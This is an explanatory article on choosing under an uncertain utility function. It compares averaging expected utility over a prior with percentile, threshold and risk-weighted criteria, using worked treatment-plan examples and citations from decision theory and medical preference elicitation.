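# Choosing with an uncertain utility function: expected utility and confidence thresholds

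## What it means to be uncertain about a utility function

Decision theory studies how to choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. Its standard advice requires a probability for each possible outcome and a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number according to how strongly the person concerned prefers it. Textbooks usually treat the utility function as known, but a doctor who meets a new patient does not know how that patient weighs a longer life against a painful treatment, and the patient may not know either. Choosing with an uncertain utility function means choosing when several functions could be right, with some idea of how likely each one is to be right.

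The problem arises in medicine, economics, and the design of software that recommends things to people or acts for them. Describing the uncertainty is easier than deciding whether to choose by the average over the candidate functions or to require an option that is acceptable under nearly all of them.

### Lotteries and the standard gamble

Few options lead to one outcome for certain. A *lottery*, in the technical sense, is a probability distribution over outcomes, and a course of treatment is a lottery just as a raffle ticket is. The *expected utility* of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability. In symbols, for an option d and a utility function u,

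EU(d, u) = Σ Pr(s | d) × u(s),

where the sum runs over all outcomes s. The numbers count as a utility function for a given set of preferences if, of any two lotteries, the one the person prefers has the higher expected utility.

Expected utility depends on more than the ranking of outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Suppose that getting wet has utility 0, staying dry but carrying the umbrella 5, and walking dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella then has expected utility 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the utilities are instead 2, 4 and 8, the outcomes keep their order, but leaving the umbrella has expected utility 4.4 and taking it has 4, so the walker should leave it. The choice depends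 on the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes. Adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying every utility by the same positive number, doesn't change which option is best, so the zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary.

*Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2007) describes the *standard gamble*, the classic way to measure the gaps. The best outcome is assigned utility 1 and the worst utility 0. The person then chooses between getting an intermediate outcome x for certain and a lottery that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst with probability 1 − p. If the person is indifferent at a certain p, the two options have the same expected utility, so u(x) = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

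Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, describe the medical version. The patient imagines having a condition that limits their activities, and a pill that cures it with probability p and otherwise causes a painless death. The interviewer asks whether they would take the pill, then repeats the question with other values of p until the answer changes. Each answer only narrows the range of possible utilities, so someone who takes the pill at 90% and refuses it at 80% has a utility for the condition between 0.8 and 0.9.

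Researchers still use the method, and they can choose the zero and unit freely because the choice doesn't change the preferences being represented. *Individual Utilities of Life Satisfaction Reveal Inequality Aversion Unrelated to Political Alignment*, published in 2026, reports each participant's utilities with death at 0 and the best state at 1. For estimation, it sets death at 0 and the next-worst state at 1, because otherwise the middle utilities of very risk-averse participants would be so close to 1 that rounding would make them equal.

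### Why the numbers stay uncertain

Uncertainty about a person's utility function arises mostly because an interviewer cannot ask enough questions or get exact answers. Chajewska and colleagues studied prenatal testing, where a woman chooses between two tests for chromosomal abnormality, both of which raise the risk of miscarriage, or no test at all. An outcome combines the type of test, the health of the fetus, whether and how the pregnancy ends early, what the woman comes to know, and whether she can have a later pregnancy, which gives 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 108 combinations. Chajewska and Koller (2000), in *Utilities as Random Variables*, count 66 after discarding the very unlikely ones, and report that interviewers got through about ten outcomes an hour. A full interview would therefore last more than six hours, and practitioners told them that inconsistent answers become much more common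 after the first few questions, as fatigue sets in.

Clinics have often avoided this problem by using the same utility function for every patient. One result was the recommendation that all women over 35 have prenatal testing. Chajewska and colleagues object that the best choice in their model depended heavily on how each woman felt about a miscarriage and about having a child with Down's syndrome, which seems a strong reason not to use one function for everyone.

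Measurement noise is a separate problem, and more patience would not remove it. Different methods give different numbers for the same person. *QALYs without bias?* (Lipman, Brouwer and Attema, 2019) compared the standard gamble with the time trade-off, in which people state how much length of life they would give up to live in full health. The two methods gave significantly different values for three health states. The differences disappeared once the researchers corrected for loss aversion, the way people distort probabilities, and the fact that a further year of life need not always add the same utility. So some of the error is evidently systematic and can be modelled.

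Some of the uncertainty looks more like plain inconsistency. In *Examining the Feasibility and Acceptability of Valuing the Arabic Version of SF-6D*, a Lebanese study from 2020, interviewers repeated standard gambles with 21 people after three or four weeks. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 when the two sets of answers agree perfectly, was 0.667, and six of the 21 swapped the order of the worst states. In *Test-retest reliability of the Online Elicitation of Personal Utility Functions (OPUF) approach* (Moolla, Schneider and colleagues, 2025), 220 Germans ranked and weighted nine aspects of health and wellbeing twice, two weeks apart. Only 42% put the same aspect first both times, and the correlation was 0.12 for the number that anchors each person's scale to death. The German study used rating tasks, not gambles, so its figures may not carry over. Still, the averages for the whole group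 were much the same both times. It seems quite possible to know a population's typical utilities fairly well while knowing rather little about those of any one member.

An adviser is in a worse position when the person cannot answer at all. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) concerns patients who have lost the capacity to decide. It points out that often no treatment is medically superior, so the choice depends on how the patient would have weighed the risks and benefits. Surrogates who decide on a patient's behalf are only moderately good at guessing this. In the studies collected in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (2024), the median rate of agreement between surrogate and patient was 71%.

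People can be wrong about themselves too, especially about things they have not tried. According to *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation*, people tend to underestimate how far they will adapt to an impairment. When members of the public value blindness, they may be thinking of the shock of going blind rather than years of being blind, and they rate chronic conditions lower than patients who live with them do. Houlding (2008), in *Sequential decision making with adaptive utility*, develops a theory for choosers who start out unsure of their own preferences, an idea he credits to the economist Richard Cyert and the statistician Morris DeGroot. Not every such case is clearly one of ignorance. Perhaps going blind changes what a person prefers, in which case there was no single function to discover beforehand. Chajewska and colleagues suggest that probabilities could represent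 such changes too, though they grant that this is philosophically more controversial. Most of the literature makes the simpler assumption that one of the candidate functions is right and the chooser does not know which.

### A prior over utility functions

Chajewska and colleagues proposed treating utility as a random variable instead of trying to find the exact function. A *prior* over utility functions is a probability distribution over the candidates at the moment of choice, and it already reflects everything learned so far. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) gives the formal version (a POMDP is a model of step-by-step decisions in which part of the situation stays hidden). The options and the probabilities of their outcomes are fixed, the utility of each outcome lies between 0 and 1, and a density P over all such utility functions expresses the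 uncertainty. For any one function u, the formula above gives a single expected utility EU(d, u) for option d. Since u is uncertain, each option has a probability distribution over expected utilities, for instance a 70% chance of 0.9 and a 30% chance of 0.2.

A patient may be unsure whether an operation will succeed, and also unsure how much success would be worth. Given a single utility function, averaging over the possible outcomes of the operation needs no further defence, because the function represents the patient's preferences only if the patient ranks lotteries by their expected utility. This does not by itself settle how to handle uncertainty about what success is worth.

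The oldest way to get the probabilities is to estimate them from a database of earlier people, as Chajewska and colleagues did with the utility functions of 51 pregnant women. Chajewska and Koller use a richer model in which the population divides into several types, with the utilities of each type scattered around their own mean, and in which each recorded answer equals the person's true utility plus random error. Because people answer so inconsistently, a prior without the error term would treat every mistake in an answer as a difference in values. They also look for utility functions that split into a sum of smaller parts, since these have far fewer numbers to learn. Others would start from cruder data, such as demographics. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024) notes that demographic variables predict treatment choices in the aggregate,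 and that a predictor built on them might do better than most next of kin, at least for patients whose wishes are not too unusual.

Bayes' rule then updates the prior with the person's own answers. It multiplies the probability of each candidate function by the probability that someone with that function would give the answer received, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Boutilier allows for mistakes by assuming a fixed error rate for each type of question. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a patient's utility for some condition is above 0.7, and that patients answer such questions wrongly one time in ten. If this patient's answer puts it above 0.7, the probability rises to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or about 79%. An answer can also shift beliefs about preferences the person hasn't been asked about. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues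 (2026) learn from the complete profiles of earlier users which preferences go together (people who want detailed explanations often want worked examples). They then use five questions to predict a new user's whole profile, though the users in their tests were simulated. The prior matters a great deal early on because, as *Preference Construction* (2025) observes, a handful of pairwise comparisons has only a marginal effect on the distribution.

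Observed choices can be used in the same way as answers. Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, use a standard model in which a traveller is more likely to pick an alternative the higher its utility, so every trip is evidence about how the traveller trades time against money. To form a prior before the first trip, they ask a language model how much a traveller with a given description would pay to save an hour. On London travel data, where this helped most, the prior predicted 62% of choices correctly without using any earlier choices by the traveller, compared with 22% for an uninformed prior and 78% for one fitted to other travellers. Over seven datasets, the language model's prior was about as useful as data from 6 to 40 surveyed people, by a measure that penalises misplaced confidence. The model's estimates of its own uncertainty were much worse. In a trial on Swiss travel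 data, the ranges it gave had to be widened about sixteenfold before the prior learned well. For a rule that depends on the tail of the distribution, a prior with the wrong width could matter more than one with a slightly wrong centre.

Sometimes there is no credible probability distribution over the possible utility functions. In that case, Braziunas and Boutilier use rules that require only a list of those functions. The two criteria compared below also require their probabilities.

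### Three treatment plans

An adviser must choose among three treatment plans for a patient. The patient has one of four utility functions, and the table gives the adviser's prior and the utility of each plan under each function.

| Patient's utility function | Probability | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 100 | 65 | 50 |
| Second | 0.30 | 80 | 65 | 50 |
| Third | 0.15 | 20 | 62 | 50 |
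| Fourth | 0.05 | 10 | 0 | 45 |

Each score is already an expected utility over the medical outcomes. The 20 for plan A under the third function could, for example, come from a one-in-five chance of an outcome worth 100 and a four-in-five chance of one worth 0. We also assume for now that the scores share a scale, so 50 under one function is worth as much as 50 under another. This is a substantial assumption, because the zero and unit of every utility function can be chosen arbitrarily.

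Plan A is best under the first two utility functions, which have a combined probability of 80%. Plan B is best under the third and plan C under the fourth.

The *averaging criterion* picks the option with the highest utility averaged over the prior. Boutilier elsewhere calls this expected expected utility. It selects plan A, which averages 77.5, compared with 61.3 for B and 49.75 for C. The *percentile criterion* picks the option that reaches the highest utility with at least a required probability, called the *confidence level*. At a confidence level of 90%, it selects plan B, which reaches 62, compared with 50 for C and 20 for A.

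## Averaging utility over the prior

The averaging criterion ranks each option d by its expected expected utility under the prior P:

EEU(d) = Σ P(u) × EU(d, u),

where the sum runs over the candidate functions u. For plan A, this is 0.50 × 100 + 0.30 × 80 + 0.15 × 20 + 0.05 × 10 = 77.5.

### The mean utility function

This sum contains two averages, one over medical outcomes and one over the patient's possible utility functions. Their order makes no difference, provided the outcomes have the same probabilities whichever function is right:

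Σᵤ P(u) × Σₛ Pr(s | d) × u(s) = Σₛ Pr(s | d) × ū(s), where ū(s) = Σᵤ P(u) × u(s).

The *mean utility function* ū gives each outcome its average utility under the prior. Expected utility is linear in the utility function, so averaging the functions and then taking the expected utility gives the same number as taking the expected utilities and then averaging them. A chooser who follows the averaging criterion can therefore replace the prior with ū.

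Suppose plan A always cures the patient, with a 20% chance of no side effects and an 80% chance of lasting ones. The following utilities would produce plan A's scores.

| Patient's utility function | Probability | Cure without side effects | Cure with side effects | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Second | 0.30 | 100 | 75 | 80 |
| Third | 0.15 | 100 | 0 | 20 |
| Fourth | 0.05 | 50 | 0 | 10 |
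| Mean utility function | | 97.5 | 72.5 | 77.5 |

The bottom row gives 0.2 × 97.5 + 0.8 × 72.5 = 77.5, the same as before.

This saves a lot of work, because Chajewska and colleagues can find the best strategy for prenatal testing with the ordinary methods for known utilities, using the mean utility of each outcome. They can estimate the means by drawing utility functions at random from the prior, or calculate them more directly when the prior is a mixture of bell curves. The mean utility function may not match any patient's own. If half of all patients rate a side effect at 100 and the other half at 0, its mean utility is 50.

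Two priors with the same mean function always lead to the same choice, however widely they spread. If the adviser were certain that the patient's utilities were 97.5 and 72.5, plan A would still score 77.5. By this criterion, plan A is exactly as good as a plan that scores 77.5 under all four functions, even though plan A has a one-in-five chance of scoring 20 or less. Most of the disagreement about averaging comes down to whether that is acceptable. (The spread does matter if the chooser can ask questions before deciding.)

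The shortcut fails when the outcomes depend on which utility function is right. Houlding gives an example with two cake shops. One sells only chocolate cake, while the other stocks either carrot or sponge, and the customer is unsure which of those she prefers. Suppose her favourite of the two has utility 10 and the other 2, each is equally likely to be her favourite, and chocolate has utility 7. Carrot and sponge both have a mean utility of 6, so the chocolate shop looks better. But if the other shop's owner guesses his customers' tastes correctly 80% of the time, going there has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4. Similar cases could arise in medicine, for instance if patients who dread a treatment are less likely to complete it. The averaging criterion still applies, but the chooser must average over outcomes and utility functions together.

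### Average regret

An adviser might prefer to consider how much worse off a mistake would leave the patient. The *regret* of an option under a given utility function is the utility of the best available option minus that option's utility. Plan A's regret is zero under the first two functions because it is the best plan under both. Its regret is 62 − 20 = 42 under the third and 45 − 10 = 35 under the fourth. Its average regret is 0.15 × 42 + 0.05 × 35 = 8.05.

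Minimising average regret always selects the same option as maximising average utility. If the adviser could learn the right function before choosing, the patient would get 100, 80, 62 or 45, which averages 85.55 over the prior. Every plan's average regret is 85.55 minus its average utility, which gives 24.25 for plan B and 35.80 for plan C.

Adding another plan can't reverse this ranking. If a new plan scored 100 under the fourth function and 0 under the others, the average regrets of A, B and C would each rise by 0.05 × 55 = 2.75, and A would stay ahead. This applies only to average regret; minimising the worst possible regret is a different rule. Chajewska and colleagues use average regret, which they call expected utility loss, to decide when they have asked a patient enough questions.

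### Adaptive utility

Cyert and DeGroot developed the idea in the 1970s under the name *adaptive utility*. In *Adaptive Utility*, Cyert and DeGroot (1987) complain that decision theory lets people revise their probabilities when they get new information, but not their utilities. In their models, a person compares how much they expected to enjoy something with how much they did, and updates their beliefs about their own utility function by Bayes' rule. Houlding's standard example is a shopper who has eaten many apples but never a banana. She can look at the banana, smell it and ask her friends about it, but she can't taste it before buying.

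For a single choice this adds nothing, since the shopper should act as though her mean utility function were her real one. But over a series of choices, she may choose differently when the same fruit is offered a second time. It can also make sense to start with the fruit that looks slightly worse, if eating it would teach her more. Cyert and DeGroot (1987), in *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility*, describe such exploration as an investment that yields information.

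Computer scientists adopted the averaging rule when they began writing software to question people about their preferences. Chajewska and colleagues describe choosing under an uncertain utility function as an easy problem with a well-known answer, and they devote most of their paper to selecting good questions. Boutilier also connects the approach with game theory, where a player who doesn't know what the other players want represents that uncertainty with a probability distribution over their utility functions.

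Cyert and DeGroot had said little about why anyone should average utility over the prior. Houlding tried to justify the rule by deriving it from the usual axioms of rational choice.

### The argument from the axioms

The standard gamble suggests an informal version of the argument. If a condition has utility 0.9, living with it is as good as a 90% chance of the best outcome and a 10% chance of the worst. Suppose the patient's utility for the condition is 0.9 with probability 70% and 0.2 with probability 30%. Living with the condition looks as good as a two-stage gamble that gives the best outcome with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69, which is the average utility. Uncertainty about the utility becomes uncertainty about the probability of the best outcome, and only the average of that probability matters for a single gamble.

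Stated in full, the argument has three premises.

1. Which utility function is right can be treated as a state of the world, like whether an operation will succeed.
2. Preferences over options obey the usual axioms of expected utility, including the *sure-thing principle*, by which states where two options give the same result do not affect which option is better.
3. The candidate utility functions have a common scale.

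The chooser should therefore rank options by their average utility. Houlding's proof applies the axioms twice. He first applies them under each candidate utility function, which gives every option its ordinary expected utility. He then treats these expected utilities as outcomes, so that plan A becomes a lottery with a 50% chance of 100, a 30% chance of 80, a 15% chance of 20 and a 5% chance of 10. Applied to such lotteries, the axioms imply that, for some function v, the chooser maximises the average of v(utility). Houlding argues that v can leave the utilities unchanged, so that a utility of 80 counts as 80.

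That last step matters because if v were the square root, for example, the chooser would be cautious about the scores while still obeying the axioms for lotteries over them. Houlding rules this out by defining a common scale, on which a score of 50 under one function must be exactly as good as an even chance of 100 under another function and 0 under a third. The scale therefore already reflects any caution the chooser feels about such gambles, and averaging follows almost automatically. If the adviser built the scale differently, such as by giving every function's best outcome 100 and its worst outcome 0, the proof would not establish whether to average those numbers.

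Meacham and Weisberg object more broadly that *representation theorems* can't justify the rule that people should maximise expected utility. Such a theorem proves that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms can be described as maximising the expectation of some utility function. If Meacham and Weisberg are right, Houlding's theorem still shows which assumptions lead to averaging, but people who doubt the rule can reasonably ask for independent reasons to accept those assumptions.

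### Is a utility function like a fact about the world?

The first premise fits some cases very well. Houlding describes a study by Erdem and Keane of detergent purchases by 3,000 American households over three years. The study assumed that buyers were unsure of a brand's qualities and learned about them through use and advertising. Someone who doesn't know whether a detergent removes stains is uncertain about the detergent. Much of what people call uncertainty about their preferences is probably of this kind, and averaging over it is no more controversial than averaging over uncertainty about the weather.

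Bradley's *Decision Theory* (2014) sets out the framework that most of the field takes from the statistician Leonard Savage. States of the world are the possible facts that affect the result of acting, consequences are the features that matter to the chooser, and an option determines a consequence for each state. Savage requires that the choice doesn't causally affect which state obtains, and that a consequence is equally desirable in every state.

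Treating utility functions as states breaks the rule about desirability, because a cure with lasting side effects is worth 100 under the first function and 0 under the third. Houlding's remedy is to make the patient's preferences part of the outcome. "Living with the side effects as someone who doesn't mind them" then has a fixed utility, as does "living with them as someone who can't stand them". But the patient must then compare situations that nobody could choose between, since people can't select their own tastes. Houlding admits that this is far from trivial. In defence, he points out that ordinary decision theory also relies on hypothetical choices, but it is surely easier to imagine a different prize than to imagine having different values.

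Savage's ban on causal influence is a problem if a treatment changes the patient's preferences. Someone who loses mobility after an operation may come to care less about it. The adviser could use different probabilities for each plan, but would still have to decide whether the patient's earlier or later preferences should count. Houlding avoids the problem by assuming that true preferences are fixed and that only beliefs about them change.

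A person may also have no true utility function to be uncertain about. A patient could fully understand what two treatments would be like and still be unable to say which result matters more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a disagreement about what utility functions are. Some philosophers think that preferences define them, in which case a person without settled preferences has no hidden utility function for a prior to describe. Others think that utility measures something real, such as the strength of a desire, and that a person can be mistaken about it. The assumption that there is a fact to be uncertain about looks safer when one person advises another. If a patient has settled preferences that the adviser doesn't know, then the adviser is missing a fact on either view.

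Even if there is a fact about which utility function is right, people might reasonably treat it differently from other facts. Nau (2001), in *Uncertainty Aversion With Second-Order Probabilities and Utilities*, models choosers who obey the axioms only within groups of events that have similar degrees of uncertainty. Such a chooser could average over medical outcomes in the usual way but be more cautious about a patient's values. They could even obey the sure-thing principle across utility functions, by using the square root for v. They would reject the axiom that ties the two kinds of uncertainty together.

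Suppose two utility functions are equally likely, and that treatment Y scores 100 under one and 0 under the other, while treatment Z does the reverse. A cautious chooser of this sort rates Y and Z as equally good but would rather toss a coin between them, because before the toss the expected utility is 50 under both functions. Once the coin has selected Y or Z, though, the chooser would like to toss it again. If each toss cost a small fee, they could go on paying indefinitely. They can avoid this by resolving in advance to accept the first toss, but after the coin lands they would prefer to abandon that plan.

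### The sure-thing principle

Averaging obeys the sure-thing principle because any score that two options share cancels out of the comparison. The percentile criterion does not obey the principle. Another patient, for example, has three possible utility functions and a choice between two plans that score the same under the third.

| Patient's utility function | Probability | Plan D | Plan E |
|---|---|---|---|
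| First | 0.88 | 50 | 80 |
| Second | 0.07 | 50 | 10 |
| Third | 0.05 | Same as E | Same as D |

Suppose the required confidence level is 90%. If the shared score is 100, plan E reaches 80 with probability 93% and plan D only reaches 50, so the percentile criterion selects E. If the shared score is 0, plan E reaches 80 with probability 88%, so the highest level it reaches with at least 90% probability is 10, and the criterion selects D. Averaging favours E by 23.6 points in both cases. Anyone who uses the percentile criterion must therefore explain why a score that is the same for both plans should affect the choice between them.

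The economist Maurice Allais published the best-known case against the principle in 1953. A lottery with 100 numbered tickets, where the chooser gets one at random, illustrates his case.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe option, first choice | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Risky option, first choice | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| Safe option, second choice | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
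| Risky option, second choice | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Most people take the safe option in the first choice and the risky option in the second. No utility function allows both. If the utility of $0 is set at 0, preferring the safe option in the first choice requires 0.11 × u($1 million) to be greater than 0.10 × u($5 million), and preferring the risky option in the second requires it to be smaller. The two choices differ only in what tickets 12 to 100 pay, and within each choice those tickets pay the same under both options.

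A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of the philosopher Lara Buchak's book *Risk and Rationality* lists three possible responses to the paradox. One can reject expected utility theory, call the usual preferences irrational, or redescribe the outcomes so that the conflict disappears. On the redescription view, winning nothing after turning down a certain million is worse than merely winning nothing, because it comes with regret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that critics worry the axioms may no longer rule anything out if outcomes can be divided up this freely. Cyert and DeGroot blamed the paradox on the assumption that utilities are fixed. Houlding defends their theory but disagrees with them on this point. Adaptive utility could explain the choices only if people learned something about their own preferences just by being offered the lotteries.

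Buchak's argument against expected utility theory begins with the idea that people can be cautious for different reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup for certain to an even chance of two cups or none. One can't tolerate a second cup. The other would enjoy it as much as the first, but cares more about being sure to get some coffee. Expected utility theory has to represent both preferences by treating the second cup as worth less than the first, which seems wrong for the second drinker.

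This distinction is especially relevant to the treatment plans. People are often cautious about money because an extra dollar is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one. But the scores in the table are utilities, so they already account for any such effect. Someone who is still cautious about them must have a reason more like the second coffee drinker's.

In Buchak's *risk-weighted expected utility*, a function r determines how much weight the chooser gives to improvements that occur only with some probability. Arrange an option's possible scores from worst to best as x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, and let pᵢ be the probability of getting at least xᵢ. The value of the option is

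x₁ + r(p₂) × (x₂ − x₁) + r(p₃) × (x₃ − x₂) + …

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary averaging. If r(p) = p², and the utilities of $0, $1 million and $5 million are 0, 1 and 2, it reproduces the usual Allais choices. Applying the same r to the three treatment plans' scores gives 62.4 for A, 57.9 for B and 49.5 for C, so plan A remains the best. With the more cautious r(p) = p³, plan A gets 10 + 0.857 × 10 + 0.512 × 60 + 0.125 × 20 = 51.8, B gets 54.7 and C gets 49.3. Someone can therefore prefer plan B without using a threshold, but only if they are quite strongly averse to risk.

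The percentile criterion is formally an extreme case of this rule. If r is 0 for probabilities below the confidence level and 1 for those at or above it, the formula returns the highest score that the option reaches with the required probability. Buchak's arguments give the criterion some support because they suggest that a rational person may violate the sure-thing principle, but they don't show that anyone should weigh probabilities so abruptly.

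Critics dispute whether Buchak's theory handles the Allais choices. In *Replies to Commentators*, Buchak (2017) gave two answers to an earlier criticism by Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg. *No escape from Allais* (Thoma and Weisberg 2019) lists technical and philosophical problems with both. They hold that her theory applies only when the outcomes include everything the chooser cares about, and that it is then hard to reproduce the usual preferences with it. A million dollars is not a final outcome in this sense, because the winner's life could still go well or badly. The treatment plans raise a similar problem, because their scores are averages over medical outcomes. With r(p) = p³, plan A is worth 51.8 if the formula uses the four scores and 49.1 if it uses the utilities of the possible cures directly, whereas averaging gives 77.5 either way.

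The most widely discussed objection to dropping the principle is that people who do so make plans they later want to change. They may also turn down free information. When plans D and E have a shared score of 0, for example, the percentile criterion selects D, which has a value of 50. Suppose someone offers to tell the adviser, at no cost, whether the third function is the right one. If it is, the choice between D and E doesn't matter. If it isn't, the probability of the first function rises to 0.88 / 0.95, or about 93%, and the criterion now selects E. Before the adviser hears the answer, though, accepting the offer amounts to choosing E, which has a value of only 10, so the adviser would rather not be told.

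Defenders of Buchak's theory and its relatives can reply that a sensible person makes a plan and keeps to it, or that some inconsistency over time is acceptable for the sake of taking risk seriously. The first reply is reasonable for someone who can bind themselves to a plan. It is harder for an adviser to accept, because after learning that the third function had been ruled out, they would have to recommend plan D even though their own criterion now favours E. Averaging never creates this problem, which seems a real advantage wherever the adviser expects to learn more about the patient. This advantage may matter less in a single decision for someone who can no longer answer questions.

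### Taking risks with someone else's preferences

Someone willing to average over their own possible utility functions might still hesitate to do so for another person. Each candidate function includes the patient's attitude to medical risk, but not their attitude to the risk that an adviser misjudges their values. By choosing plan A, the adviser accepts a 20% chance of such a mistake on the patient's behalf.

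One reply is that every available plan involves a gamble of this kind. Plan B is the best plan only under the third function, which has a probability of 15%. There is a 50% chance that it gives the patient a utility of 65 when another plan would have given them 100. An adviser who recommends B because it feels safer is also taking a risk with the patient's preferences, and the expected loss of utility is larger.

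A clinic that applies the same rule to many patients faces an objection about fairness between them. If the prior describes its patients accurately, giving plan A to 1,000 of them will give about 800 their best plan, while about 150 get 20 instead of 62 and about 50 get 10 instead of 45. The benefits to the majority don't compensate those who do badly, because they are different people. This objection doesn't carry over directly to a choice made for one patient.

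A more serious difficulty is that advisers may have a special duty not to make people worse off. Suppose that giving no treatment would score 30 under every utility function. Plan A then has a 20% chance of leaving the patient worse off than no treatment would, compared with 5% for plan B and zero for plan C. Averaging treats a loss below 30 the same as a missed gain of equal size above it. If the patient minds being harmed more than missing a benefit, the utility functions should already reflect that. But the adviser may have this duty whatever the patient prefers, in which case it limits the plans the adviser may consider. An adviser who must be at least 90% sure of doing no harm would have to exclude plan A, and averaging would then select plan B from the remaining plans.

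## Requiring a utility level with a given probability

An adviser who rejects any plan with more than a 10% chance of doing harm has set both a utility level and a minimum probability of reaching it. People often confuse three different rules that use such a pair of numbers.

1. The *percentile criterion* fixes the probability and picks the option that reaches the highest utility level with it.
2. The *fixed-threshold criterion* fixes the utility level and picks the option most likely to reach it.
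3. *Probability-constrained averaging* fixes both. It discards the options that fail the requirement and picks the one with the highest average utility among the rest.

Economists who study investment call all three "safety first" rules. A. D. Roy proposed a version of the second in 1952, for investors who want above all to avoid a disaster. Lester Telser proposed the third in 1955 and Shinji Kataoka the first in 1963. They addressed uncertainty about financial returns, whereas our adviser is uncertain about what the patient values.

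### The three rules on the treatment plans

The percentile criterion ranks options by their *value-at-risk*, or VaR. For an option d and a confidence level c,

VaR(d, c) = the highest y for which P(EU(d, u) ≥ y) ≥ c.

An option's VaR at level c is the score at which the total probability, added up from the best score to the worst, first reaches c. Plan A scores at least 100 with probability 50%, at least 80 with probability 80%, and at least 20 with probability 95%, so its VaR at 90% is 20. Banks use the same measure for money, though they usually state it as a loss they are unlikely to exceed. Here, a higher VaR is always better.

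| Confidence level | VaR of plan A | VaR of plan B | VaR of plan C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 50% | 100 | 65 | 50 | A |
| Above 50%, up to 80% | 80 | 65 | 50 | A |
| Above 80%, up to 95% | 20 | 62 | 50 | B |
| Above 95% | 10 | 0 | 45 | C |

At 100% the rule compares the worst scores, and at 50% it compares medians. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (Behzadian, Russel and colleagues, 2021) describes a level around 95% as a common choice, because it gives a meaningful guarantee without being overly conservative. For the treatment plans, 95% happens to be the last level at which B wins.

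The fixed-threshold criterion instead sets a required score and picks the plan most likely to reach it. If the adviser wants a score of at least 70, it picks A, which succeeds with probability 80%, while the other plans never do. With a threshold of 60, plan B succeeds with probability 95%, A with 80% and C never. With a threshold of 45, C is certain to succeed and B comes second. Ties are common under this rule. At a threshold of 65, A and B both have an 80% chance of success, so the adviser needs some further reason to prefer A's 100 or 80 to B's 65.

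The first two rules use the same information, because an option reaches the level y with probability at least c exactly when its VaR at c is at least y. But to use the rule that fixes c, the adviser must judge how large a chance of falling short is acceptable, whereas the rule that fixes y requires judging which scores are good enough.

Probability-constrained averaging requires both judgements. If the plan must score at least 45 with probability 90%, A fails, B and C pass, and B wins because it averages 61.3 against C's 49.75. If the minimum is 20, A also passes and wins with its average of 77.5. If the minimum is 70, no plan passes and the adviser needs a fallback rule, whereas the other two rules always return at least one option. However, constrained averaging counts how far an option exceeds the minimum, which seems sensible once the patient is reasonably safe.

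### Uncertain values and uncertain outcomes

Suppose that a treatment has equal chances of leading to an outcome worth 100 and an outcome worth 0 under all four utility functions. It has an expected utility of 50 under every function, so its VaR over the prior is 50 at every confidence level. The adviser knows what the treatment is worth to the patient and is uncertain only about how it will turn out. If the threshold applied to the patient's realised utility instead, the VaR at 90% would be 0.

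Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, use two thought experiments to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. In the first, someone applies the same strategy many times in a single known system, and the results vary through luck. In the second, someone draws many systems from a prior and averages out the luck within each. The averages still vary because the systems differ. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues call the first variation internal and the second parametric, and note that VaR in finance usually concerns the internal kind. Meraklı and Küçükyavuz (2019), in *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, apply risk measures to the parametric kind in a study of relief for slow-onset disasters. They aim to avoid high long-term losses from not knowing the system's true costs and probabilities.

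Putting the threshold on realised utility can give a plan a higher or lower VaR than calculating it over the prior, depending on the confidence level. Plan A could, as before, consist of a certain cure with an 80% chance of lasting side effects. Across the patient's four possible utility functions and the two medical outcomes, realised utility is then at least 75 with probability 83%. At a confidence level of 82%, plan A therefore has a VaR of 75 by realised utility but only 20 over the prior. At 90%, its VaR is 0 by realised utility and still 20 over the prior.

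A good reason to apply the threshold to the scores is that they already reflect the patient's own attitude to medical risk. An adviser who rejects the coin flip because it might end at 0 overrules that attitude, while one who applies the threshold to the scores is cautious only about their own ignorance. The drawback is that patients could easily mistake a 95% probability that plan B is worth at least 62 to them for a 95% probability that they will end up with an outcome worth at least 62.

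### Sequences of decisions with uncertain rewards

*Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty* (Delage and Mannor, 2010) applied the percentile criterion to problems with many steps. A *Markov decision process* describes a system that moves between states. At each step the chooser takes an action and receives a reward that depends on the state and the action, and the system moves to a new state with known probabilities. A *policy* specifies what to do in each state, and the usual goal is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, with later rewards discounted.

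The rewards serve as a utility function, and the chooser may be just as unsure of them. An earlier conference paper by Delage and Mannor, *Percentile Optimization in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Application to Efficient Exploration*, mentions that designers estimate such numbers from data, learn them from experience or set them by hand. Because the numbers are uncertain, a strategy's actual performance often differs considerably from what its designer expected.

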